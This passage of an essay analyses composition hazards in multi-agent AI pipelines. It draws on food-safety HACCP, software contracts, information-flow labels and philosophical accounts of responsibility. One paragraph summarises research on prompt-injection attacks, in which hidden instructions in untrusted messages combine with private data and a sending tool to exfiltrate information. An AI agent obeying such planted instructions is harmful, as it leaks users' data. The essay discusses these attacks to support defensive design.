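6. Verify that the system works, for instance by testing an occasional curry in a laboratory.
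7. Keep records.

This comparison takes a few minutes and stops the mustard before anyone cooks with it. A laboratory test of the finished curry comes later and costs more. It can also miss a rare mistake if the company tests only a sample of batches. The FDA says that testing for microbes is seldom a good way to monitor a control point, because the results take too long. Companies still test finished products, but mainly to check that the earlier controls work.

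HACCP is weak on composition hazards because of how it defines a hazard. Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), the international code, defines a hazard as a biological, chemical or physical agent in food that could harm health. By that definition, the hazard is the mustard, not the mismatch between the pot and the label. Mustard is a normal ingredient of many curries, so a team checking the ingredients for dangerous ones might well accept it. The team would notice the mismatch only if it treated the label as one of the safety controls.

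### Contracts between the steps

After choosing a control point, engineers must still specify exactly what each step should deliver to the next. Computer scientists write this as a contract that pairs an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it delivers when the assumption holds. Checking a system this way is called assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form, if one component always guarantees A, and another guarantees G whenever A holds, the two together guarantee G. Engineers must therefore make sure that each assumption is covered by some component's guarantee.

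The kitchen's existing rules look like this as contracts.

| Agent | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Suppliers' data sheets are correct | Every delivery comes with a data sheet that lists its allergens |
| Storage | Every delivery has a data sheet | A substitute gets the code of the product it replaces |
| Preparation | The code identifies the right ingredient | The pot contains only ingredients whose codes are in the recipe |
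| Labelling | The recipe record lists every allergen in the pot | The label lists every allergen in the pot |

The labelling agent's assumption would hold if everything filed under one code had the same allergens, but storage doesn't guarantee that. A reviewer could find this gap on paper before the kitchen bought any mustard.

A stricter contract would have stopped the mustard. Storage would guarantee that two products share a code only if their data sheets list the same allergens. The mustard blend would then need a new code, and cooking would stop until someone updated the recipe record.

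Nobody in the kitchen can guarantee that a supplier's data sheet is correct, so that assumption remains. The company has to test the spice, choose suppliers it trusts, or accept the risk. The false certificate in the Panamanian syrup case was the same kind of unsupported assumption, and every later buyer depended on it.

Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the storage agent relies on the preparation agent to catch unfamiliar ingredients, while the preparation agent relies on the storage agent to file them correctly. Both could neglect their checks without breaking either contract, because each contract applies only if the other agent does its part. Computer scientists avoid this by requiring each component to keep its guarantee until after the other has broken its own, so neither can be the first to fail.

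Car makers face the same problem with parts that suppliers design for many vehicles. ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electronic systems, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier of a computer chip, for example, writes down what it assumes about the car and about the safety requirements the chip will have to meet. A car maker that uses the chip must verify those assumptions for the actual vehicle. If one is false, engineers have to analyse the effect and change the chip or the car. Such a list could have helped the rental company on the Washington coast, because a local manager who saw the anti-theft device's assumption in writing might have thought of the ferries.

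A more expensive example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. It stored a value related to horizontal speed in a format that could hold numbers only up to 32,767. That was enough for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the value exceeded the limit. The main guidance unit and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The software worked as its designers had intended, but nobody had tested it against Ariane 5's flight path.

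With AI agents, a contract is more useful if an ordinary program can check it. Nobody can prove that a language model will always file spices correctly, but a program can compare two allergen lists at the handoff and refuse the delivery if they differ. A program can't check a promise to "use suitable ingredients" in this way.

### Labels that travel with the data

A company can also attach the important facts to the goods or data themselves, so that the facts are passed on at every handoff. In computer security this is called information-flow control. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines it with STPA. The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues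 to explain why, revealing the appointment. No attacker is involved, and reading a calendar, moving a meeting and sending an email are all ordinary actions.

Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what they value, then turn those values into losses, as in STPA. From the losses they derive requirements, such as keeping private reasons out of emails and telling everyone promptly when a meeting moves. They then rewrite the requirements as rules that a program can enforce. Event details are private to people who aren't attending, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. A separate program would check each action before the agent could carry it out, using four lists:

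- A blocklist forbids some flows outright, such as private data going into an email.
- A "mustlist" requires others. After moving a meeting, the agent must email each attendee once.
- An allowlist lets safe actions proceed without asking anyone.
- A confirmation list sends unclear or high-stakes cases to the user.

For this to work, every tool would have to label its data as private or public and as trusted or untrusted, and state what the tool can do. The researchers tested the rules in a formal model, using a program that searched all sequences of actions up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people while following the rules. This shows that the rules are consistent and sufficient in a small model. The researchers had not yet built the program to enforce them on real tools.

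When an agent combines data from several sources, it must combine their labels too. In *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each piece of data has a label listing the places it may go, and anything made from several pieces may go only to places on all their lists. If one report may go to the archive or to staff email, and another to the archive or to a client, a summary of both may go only to the archive. Data can therefore lose permissions along the chain but never gain them. Allergen labels work the other way round, because a curry contains every allergen that any of its ingredients contains. If the kitchen's software combined the allergen lists from the actual ingredients' data sheets, it would not omit the mustard.

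Labels help only if they are accurate and the program can detect the data moving. Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to cases where data movements are visible and tool descriptions are trustworthy. An agent could still reveal information indirectly, for example by declining every meeting that overlaps with a colleague's medical appointments. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but an open market would need certification or some other source of trust.

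Another approach represents the dangerous combinations directly. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An untrusted message, a private database and a tool for sending data out can each be useful, but together they let the attacker steal information. The paper represents each such combination as a weighted link among several capabilities, much like the arrows in Spera's diagrams. When an agent is about to complete a dangerous combination, the defence looks for the least disruptive change that makes the action safe. This can keep the agent more useful than blocking the whole task would.

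Across three benchmarks, this cut the attackers' success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. But if each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a persistent attacker would have a 69% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The tests also used a known kind of attack, so they provide little evidence about accidental combinations that nobody has described.

### Choosing an action without the power to carry it out

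Some designs separate the agent's decision from its execution. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a chemistry laboratory, where an AI agent chose which of 28 samples to measure next and interpreted the results. People had prepared the samples, and a researcher approved the objective, the measuring method, the permitted samples and the maximum number of measurements. Separate software checked each of the agent's requests and controlled the instrument, which the agent could not reach directly.

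The agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. In all, it made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or postponed 12 requests. One would have started measuring before the researcher had enabled it, eight would have repeated something, and three ran into a busy instrument or a full queue. The checks caught ordinary mistakes, but none of the 12 requests was a dangerous combination of safe steps.

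The system controlled people less tightly than it controlled the agent. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the maximum number of measurements from 20 to 30. The interface didn't support this change, so it was entered directly into the campaign's record without going through the approval step. The increase proved unnecessary because the approved campaign used only 20 measurements.

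Liu and colleagues point out that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not determine whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical safety assessment before a researcher approves the limits. In the kitchen, a separate program that decided which spices could enter the stock would likewise stop the mustard only if someone had programmed it to compare allergens. Otherwise, it would accept the mustard as an approved product with a valid code.

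### What about combinations nobody has listed?

All these methods stop only the combinations that someone has listed or can derive. For the kitchen, analysts who start from "the label omits an allergen" can derive the storage rule without thinking of mustard, and a program that compares complete ingredient lists will catch any difference. A program that compares shorter lists will catch less. For example, software that recorded only the nine major allergens in American law would have no place to enter mustard, which is one of the 14 allergens that EU law requires food companies to declare.

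The valsartan contamination would have been harder to prevent with these methods. A HACCP team would have listed only the impurities it expected, and a data label would have had no field for NDMA. Analysts using STPA might have realised that Huahai could approve a new process without knowing everything it produced, and required the company to identify every unknown peak first. Analysts writing contracts could have found that the tablet makers were assuming their list of harmful impurities was complete, which no supplier could honestly guarantee. Either finding would have been valuable, but someone would still have had to work out which impurities the new process produced.

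One approach is to use conservative defaults, so that the system either blocks anything it doesn't know to be safe or asks a person. In Doshi and colleagues' design, a tool can mark data as "unsure", which triggers a request for confirmation. This covers unforeseen cases, but the agent would often have to stop and ask, because most combinations of tools would remain unreviewed. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 pairs of tools and 19,600 groups of three. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 3,500 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention.

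Companies can easily misjudge how much useful work they lose when a safeguard blocks an agent's actions. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues) separates tasks that agents completed safely from those they completed unsafely in tests with simulated airline and shop customers. If a safeguard reduces the number of completed tasks, some of the lost tasks may be ones the agent would have completed unsafely.

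A conservative default also fails if something unknown looks familiar. The mustard blend entered the kitchen's stock under a code everyone had used for years, so a rule to stop unfamiliar ingredients would have let it pass.

Giving agents fewer permissions avoids some of these problems. With ten tools instead of 50, there are only 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which a reviewer could check in about four days. It also helps against combinations nobody has thought of, because an agent can't combine a capability it doesn't have. The agent can then do less, although a tight limit is sometimes harmless. When Liu and colleagues replayed their laboratory data with different measurement limits, the agent found the best sample in every run that allowed at least eight measurements, usually around the seventh. When it was allowed to measure all 28 samples, which they tried only once, it went through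 them in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st.

Fewer permissions would not have prevented the curry from being mislabelled, however. The four agents already had narrow jobs, and the label was wrong because the labelling agent couldn't see the data sheet. Restricting what agents can read protects secrets, but it can make this kind of accident more likely. A company may need to restrict an agent's actions while giving it more information.

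The remaining option is to repeat the analysis whenever something changes. Codex Alimentarius calls for a review after any significant change, such as a new ingredient. Good records make reviews faster. In STPA, analysts link every unsafe action to the hazards it could cause, so after a change they can find the affected entries without starting again. But AI companies may change a model, a tool or an instruction every week. If each review takes a day, a team that makes one change a week will spend a fifth of its working time on reviews and be tempted to call most changes insignificant.

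Someone also has to notice the change. The kitchen's storage rule gave the new ingredient the old code, so a review triggered only by a new code would never have started. The company could instead hold and review any delivery whose data sheet differs from the last one filed under the same code.

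## How should responsibility be divided when every agent did its own job?

Reviews and contracts will not catch every dangerous combination, and when one gets through, people want to know who was responsible. In the curry kitchen, the answer is not obvious because all four agents met their requirements, and any of them could have prevented the allergic reaction by doing something nobody had asked it to do.

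The word "responsible" is part of the trouble because its meaning overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes. *Collective Responsibility Gaps* (Collins, 2018) separates three kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility concerns who helped cause the harm, and moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame for it. Prospective responsibility is a duty to do something in the future, such as compensate the customer or change the storage rule.

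In the kitchen, all four agents helped to cause the reaction, but perhaps none of them deserves much blame. The company should still pay the hospital bill and change the rule, much as a guest who accidentally breaks a vase should offer to replace it.

### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and acted voluntarily.

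Thompson noted that officials have excuses to match each of these criteria. The receiving clerk who wrote ValuJet's shipping ticket could have offered both kinds, saying that somebody else would have written the same words and that he didn't know what was in the boxes.

Such excuses are often weaker than they sound. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Nobody in the kitchen caused the whole accident, but a particular person wrote the rule that gave the mustard blend an old code. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when the type of mistake is common. A manager could not have foreseen this delivery of mustard, but any food manager should know that substitutes can contain different ingredients.

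Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. Even after everyone has been fairly blamed for their own mistakes, the harm may be far greater than those mistakes seem to account for. The approach reaches that limit sooner in a composition hazard, because the agents may have made no mistakes.

Computers give people further ways to avoid answering for harm. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies to machine learning. Besides many hands, they are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The curry company could call the storage rule a glitch and tell the customer that the AI had printed the label. It could also find that its software supplier's contract excluded any liability.

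### Can an outcome have nobody responsible for it?

Some philosophers think that responsibility can be missing altogether, and not just hard to locate. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. In their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only under three conditions:

- The person has agency, which usually includes being able to plan and to tell right from wrong.
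- The person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, meaning that it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it.
- The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

One example is two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each friend is responsible for where they went but not for the missed meeting, because going to the other place would have been just as likely to fail.

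If people did the four jobs in the kitchen, the case would be harder to classify. All four contributed, and all four had a more cautious option, such as refusing the substitute or asking for a new code. So there is no responsibility void unless the cautious option was unreasonable. Braham and van Hees assume that every available alternative is reasonable and that people have the relevant knowledge, but both points are in dispute here. Refusing may not be a reasonable option for a buyer, who would soon lose the job for rejecting approved products with correct data sheets.

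Responsibility can also fragment, with different people responsible for different features of one outcome. Braham and van Hees imagine a tied vote among three candidates for a university post, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. Ben and another candidate, Alice, both work on social choice theory. A member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie, so they are responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. Similarly, the kitchen's buyer might be responsible for mustard being in the store and the labeller for an outdated ingredient list, but neither would be responsible for the whole accident.

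Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation or gives one person the power to force any outcome. A company that wants every outcome to have someone responsible for it must therefore usually accept that people will be responsible for pieces of an outcome.

The philosopher Philip Pettit found another possible responsibility void in committee decisions. Suppose three managers will sell a curry only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and they settle each point by majority vote. Each manager votes no on a different point. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the company sells the curry although all three managers think it shouldn't. Pettit concluded that none of the managers is responsible for the decision.

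Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called conclusions like Pettit's and Thompson's too quick. The managers' case leaves room for doubt, because each cast two votes that helped the curry pass and could have objected to the voting procedure once its result became clear.

Responsibility also depends on the order in which agents act. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers three factories that each choose a lake in which to dump a pollutant. Having them choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices, is probably the worst arrangement for holding any one factory responsible. If they choose in turn, the last factory is sometimes the only one responsible, though some sequences still leave a gap in responsibility. The kitchen agents act in sequence, with the labelling agent last. But going last helps only an agent that can see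 what the others did, and the labelling agent saw only the recipe record.

### Putting numbers on each agent's part

Computer scientists have proposed formal measures that make some of these disagreements more precise. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defined an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing the agent's action would change the outcome. An action that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

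For example, if a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6.

In the kitchen example, changing any one of the four steps would have prevented the harm, so each step scores 1. Now suppose there are two buyers. One buys the spice with mustard, and the other buys a substitute sauce that also contains undeclared mustard. Correcting either purchase alone would not have prevented the harm, so k is 1 for each buyer and each scores 1/2. The storage, preparation and labelling steps still score 1.

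Failed safety checks are easy to score incorrectly. If two inspectors both missed the mustard and either could have stopped the curry, each scores 1, because either one could have prevented the harm. The score falls to 1/2 only if either failure alone would have been enough to cause the harm. An inspector's score does not fall because a colleague might have caught the problem but missed it too.

These scores don't add up to one because each measures how close one action came to being decisive, and several actions can be decisive at once. The scores for the four kitchen steps total 4, and those for the eleven voters in the 11–0 election total about 1.8. The measure is useful for finding possible repairs, but it can't determine how much each party should pay.

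Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the total benefit of cooperation among the participants. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide blame. They first measure how much each possible group of agents could have reduced the chance of the harm by coordinating, and lower that figure to account for the cost of coordinating. Each agent's share of the blame then depends on how much it adds to the groups it could join.

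If the agents know all the facts and prevention costs nothing, we can divide the blame by having the four kitchen agents join a group one at a time in random order. The first to join gives the group the power to prevent the harm, so it gets all the blame for that order. Each agent comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 1/4 of the blame. In the version with two buyers, a buyer adds something only when it joins second and the other buyer joined first. This happens in one order out of 20, so each buyer gets 1/20.

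| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Four necessary steps | 1 each | 1/4 each |
| Two buyers, either of whom brought in enough mustard | 1/2 for each buyer, 1 for each of the other three agents | 1/20 for each buyer, 3/10 for each of the other three |
| Four necessary steps plus two inspectors who could each have stopped the curry | 1 each | 1/6 each |
| An 11–0 vote | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |

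Friedenberg and Halpern defend the Shapley value as the only way of dividing blame that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first situation as in the second.

The philosopher David Cooper would probably have rejected the first requirement. In 1968, he compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. The comparison suits a composition hazard well. When four steps are all necessary, assigning 1/4 of the responsibility to each treats them fairly and equally, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of the mustard problem was in the labelling.

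Shapley shares also depend on how one counts the agents. If the company splits storage into a receiving agent and a filing agent, and both are necessary, each of the five agents now gets a 20% share. Storage's total rises from 25% to 40%, although it does the same work, and everyone else's share falls. A firm could therefore reduce its share by merging its own agents or bringing in more contractors. Anyone who uses this measure to divide costs should count firms, or whoever controls the steps, not software agents.

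People's judgments seem to follow Chockler and Halpern's measure of degree of responsibility fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a game of counting triangles. The measure predicted how people assigned responsibility better than a simple test of whether one player's answer changed the result, and better than a measure of how far each player's count was from the truth. This research shows how people assign responsibility, which may differ from how they should.

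### What an agent could have foreseen

A high degree of causal responsibility does not imply much blame. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But before firing, each knew only that he had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

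Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also take account of what it would have cost to act differently. For each alternative action, they calculate:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much the alternative would have reduced the probability of the harm, according to what the agent believed beforehand. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or zero if it would not have cost more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest result across all the alternatives.

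Suppose N is 100 and a new product code has an extra cost of 10. If the storage agent thinks that reusing the old code raises the chance of a mislabelled curry by 1 in 10,000, its blameworthiness is 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.00009. Someone who had seen the data sheet and knew how the labels were made might put the increase at 90%, which would make their blameworthiness 0.81 for the same act. An agent that foresees almost no added risk therefore gets almost no blame, even if its act was decisive.

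Judging people only by what they actually believed would reward them for not looking. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the calculation to use the beliefs an agent should have had. They describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. The doctor honestly expects no harm, but it is fair to judge the doctor by what they would have believed after reading the warnings.

In the kitchen, the buyer and the storage agent both had the data sheet, so they should have known about the mustard, though not about the recipe record. The labelling agent had no document that mentioned mustard. The company had written every instruction and could have read every record, so by the standard of what each should have known, it is much more blameworthy than any of its agents.

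Individual agents can also have almost no blame for a harm when each correctly expects the others to cause it anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and so thinks that holding back would make no difference. They all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman has almost no blame, though the group is clearly at fault.

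Friedenberg and Halpern base the group's blame on how easily the fishermen could have coordinated. The group is quite blameworthy if they could have agreed on a system of fines, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them spoke the same language.

The same reasoning applies to the three governance tiers. Coordination is easy inside one company, harder between firms under an agreement, and sometimes close to impossible in an open environment. Group blame therefore tends to fall from each tier to the next, even if the harm stays the same. So firms could lower their blame by never setting up a way to talk to each other, unless whoever judges them considers how hard coordination would have been for reasonable firms.

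### Four ways to assign the duty

The measures describe what happened, but they don't determine who should pay for the harm or who should prevent the next one. People have proposed several answers.

**One option is to share responsibility equally among everyone.** This is simple, and it seems fair when every step was equally necessary, but it can leave everyone with too little reason to act. Suppose four separate firms run the kitchen's steps and expect mislabelling to cost $100,000 a year, divided equally. Any one of them could prevent it for $30,000 a year. That would save the group $70,000 a year overall, but the firm that paid would spend $30,000 to avoid a $25,000 share of the loss, so none of them does it.

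Making every firm answer for the whole loss has the opposite problem. Each would spend $30,000 to avoid losing $100,000, and if all four did, they would spend $120,000, more than the loss. The sensible solution is for one firm to take the precaution and the other three to contribute $7,500 each. That requires an agreement, which is easy enough for four firms that already work together but very hard for strangers.

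**Responsibility should go to whoever divided the work.** The person who splits a job into parts is often the only one who has seen the whole. Thompson's later work supports a version of this called design responsibility. After a disaster, investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works. The organisation should then appoint particular people to monitor its structure and correct it. If the organisation fails again, those people can be asked to explain why, even if many others contributed to the failure.

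Thompson cites the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example of how not to assign responsibility. It deliberately avoided blaming individuals and attributed the failure to causes such as a lack of imagination. Thompson argues that this weakened its recommendations, because readers couldn't tell which jobs needed to change. Thompson doesn't require punishment, only a record of who decided what and which alternatives they had. One could give that reply to the objection that people speak more freely to an investigation that isn't looking for culprits.

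When we assign blame after the fact, this answer meets the problem of many hands again, because, as Thompson concedes, an organisation's structure is usually the work of many people over many years. The people who wrote the kitchen's instructions may never have thought they were dividing anything. Thompson therefore wants the overseer appointed in advance, but in an open environment there may be nobody with the authority to appoint one.

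**One option is to treat the group as an agent.** The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. The example of the three managers shows how this could happen, since their company judged the curry fit to sell when none of them did. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI agents. In its example, one agent gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and an orchestrator combines the results into a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

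Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly worry that a network of limited agents could together become as capable as a human across most tasks without anyone noticing. They use group agency to explain what such a network might do, and say much less about whether anyone could blame it. They do warn that many hands would make accountability hard to track in large systems.

The kitchen's four AI agents are a weak candidate for a group agent. They have no shared view about whether the label matches the curry, because none of them considers it. The company is a much better candidate because it has a way of making decisions, money to compensate the customer and the power to change the storage rule.

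Thompson argues that holding only the company responsible isn't enough either, because this treats all the company's members as equally guilty or equally innocent, and some of them will have to carry out the reforms anyway. Thompson doesn't object to fining an organisation, as long as someone also looks at what individuals did.

This answer also works less well when the agents are more loosely connected. Collins distinguishes agential, teleological and diffuse collectives. Roughly, these are groups with a procedure for making decisions together, groups that lack one but whose members pursue a common goal, and collections of people with neither. A company is agential. The kitchen, the warehouse and the printer may be only teleological unless their agreement gives them a way to make joint decisions. Buyers and sellers who meet once on the internet are diffuse, so there is no group to hold responsible.

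**A duty to ask about the next step** would require each agent to find out how the next one will use what it hands over. If the storage agent had asked what the preparation agent did with product codes, it would have learned that the preparation agent used them to choose ingredients. At SabreTech, asking the mechanics whether the canisters had been fired could have kept the canisters off the aircraft.

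Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blameworthiness gives this duty some support. In one of their examples, all seven members of a committee want a bill to pass, but it fails because some have private reasons to vote no. Members can also pressure one another, at a cost. With the beliefs and costs assumed in the example, one member who voted no has a blameworthiness of about 0.073, and another, who could have switched at lower cost, has 0.120. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022, because persuading colleagues would have improved the bill's chances. Under this measure, doing one's own part correctly reduces blame but does not remove it if a little effort would have helped the others do theirs.

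The duty is easy to meet, since each agent deals only with its neighbour and nobody has to understand the whole chain. But the neighbour's answer may be reassuring and useless. If the labelling agent had asked whether the cook was following the recipe, the preparation agent would have replied that every code matched. It would have been better to ask what had changed since the last batch, but an agent can ask that only if somebody has thought of the question. In the valsartan case, a tablet maker could have asked Huahai about every impurity it knew of and still not have heard about NDMA.

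When one company controls the chain, the strongest arrangement probably combines two of these answers. A named person should be responsible for the design of the whole, and each agent should have to report changes to the next. The overseer can then use those reports to find what the agents' rules have missed. Separate firms can agree to do the same. In an open environment, the duty to ask may be the only one of the four that a business can adopt on its own.

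### Is there a point beyond which nobody can be held accountable?

A recent theorem appears to show that dividing responsibility is sometimes impossible in principle. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, study groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. They set four requirements for a legitimate division of responsibility:

1. An agent can bear responsibility for an outcome only if its action affected the chance of that outcome.
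2. An agent's share can't be greater than the probability it could have given to the outcome before acting.
3. At least one agent must have more than a trivial share.
4. The shares must add up to one.

The theorem is about feedback loops that include at least one person and at least one AI agent. For example, a doctor reviews an AI system's advice, and the system adapts to the doctor's responses. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They call the lowest score in the loop Λ and argue that nobody in the loop can predict some outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ.

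Each agent can bear at most 1 − Λ of the responsibility, so the shares of n agents in the loop can total at most n × (1 − Λ). This total is less than one whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the accountability horizon. Suppose a trading system has three agents in the loop and a Λ of 0.7. Each agent can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 90%, which leaves 10% that nobody can bear.

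The arithmetic is correct, but the second requirement contradicts the fourth even in a case with one person, no loop and no AI system. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, knowing that there is a 5% chance of a collision, and hits another car. Nobody else did anything wrong. Under the second requirement, the driver can bear no more than 5% of the responsibility, but under the fourth, the driver must bear all of it. A share of responsibility and a probability are both numbers between 0 and 1, but there is no good reason for the probability to limit the share.

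Tibebu and Shemtaga also state that groups without feedback loops are always governable, however autonomous their agents are. The kitchen, which runs in one direction, is a counterexample. If each of its four agents would have put the chance of undeclared mustard at 1 in 10,000, their shares can total only 0.04%, leaving 99.96% of the responsibility unassigned. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the agents' probabilities add up to at least one. Tibebu and Shemtaga base that assumption on a legal test for causation, which does not depend on how much anyone foresaw.

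The main proof also has a gap. An agent that can't predict what other agents will do can sometimes still predict the outcome. If a loop produces a bad result 95% of the time, an agent with no information about the others can still expect that result with 95% confidence. The detailed proof includes a term for this background probability, but the final limit of 1 − Λ leaves it out.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and it held every time. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the program calculated the leftover responsibility with the same formula that defines the threshold. They acknowledge that the tests show only that the model is internally consistent and provide no evidence about real systems.

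The theorem does point to a real tension, though the tension can arise without a feedback loop. If foresight limits blame, the total blame for an unforeseen accident may be very small. Friedenberg and Halpern accept this, and the total in their examples is often well below one. The shares of the financial costs, however, must add up to one. The customer's hospital costs are the same whether or not anyone expected the mustard, so someone has to bear all of them, even if that is the customer. The impossibility disappears once blame is separated from the duty to repair the harm.

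### When the agents are AI systems

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If it learns from experience, even its makers may be unable to predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody can fairly be held responsible. Others, including Peter Königs, think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty.

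Thompson's point about common types of mistake considerably narrows Matthias's responsibility gap. A company can't predict each sentence that a language model will write, but it knows that such models sometimes misread documents, follow bad rules literally and leave things out of summaries. It can plan for those failures as a hospital plans for tired nurses. The remaining gap covers harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, which a new drug or bridge can also cause.

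AI agents change the conditions for responsibility. Braham and van Hees hold an agent responsible only if it can tell right from wrong, and people disagree about whether any AI system can. If none can, none of the four agents in the kitchen is responsible. The responsible party must then be among the people who chose the agents, wrote their instructions or connected them.

Even if an AI system could deserve blame, blaming it would do little for the customer. It has no money to pay compensation, and a fine or a prison sentence would have no effect on it. Writers after Matthias therefore distinguish several responsibility gaps. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but cannot find a suitable target. That gap may be permanent for some accidents, but victims can still be compensated.

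Causal scores are still useful for AI agents, as long as someone assigns each agent's share to whoever controls it. If one company runs the whole kitchen, it holds all four shares of 1/4, and the division matters only for deciding what to repair. If a warehouse runs the storage agent and a printing firm runs the labelling agent, each would start with 1/4 and the kitchen with 1/2. These shares could then be adjusted. For example, if the kitchen had told the warehouse to reuse old codes, the warehouse could reasonably argue that the kitchen should take on the warehouse's share.

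Blaming whoever divided the work is harder when the orchestrator is itself an AI system, but the same rule applies. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues tested, the manager agent often left ethical requirements out of the tasks it assigned. A company that lets such an agent divide its work should be responsible for how the work is divided.

Repair is easier with AI agents than with people in at least one way. Retrained warehouse clerks may forget what they were taught, but a company can change the storage agent's instructions once and apply the change to every copy within minutes. The company therefore has less excuse for letting the same accident happen twice. The threat of punishment works only on the people behind the agents, so it has to reach someone who can change the instructions.

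Blame often falls on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that built it.

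The kitchen could easily create such a position. Suppose that after the accident it hires someone to approve every label, and shows this person only the label and the recipe record. The next time a substitute contains an unlisted allergen, the log will show that a human approved the label. The approver will score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because refusing would have prevented the harm, and a fifth under the Shapley value. But nothing in those two documents will have given the approver a reason to refuse, and only the measure that takes foresight into account reflects this.

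A human checkpoint can fairly be judged by whether the approver sees information that differs when the work is dangerous, and has the time and authority to act on it. An approver with the data sheet, ten minutes to review it and the power to stop the line could reasonably take some of the blame. Adding an approver who lacks these gives the company someone to blame without protecting the customer.

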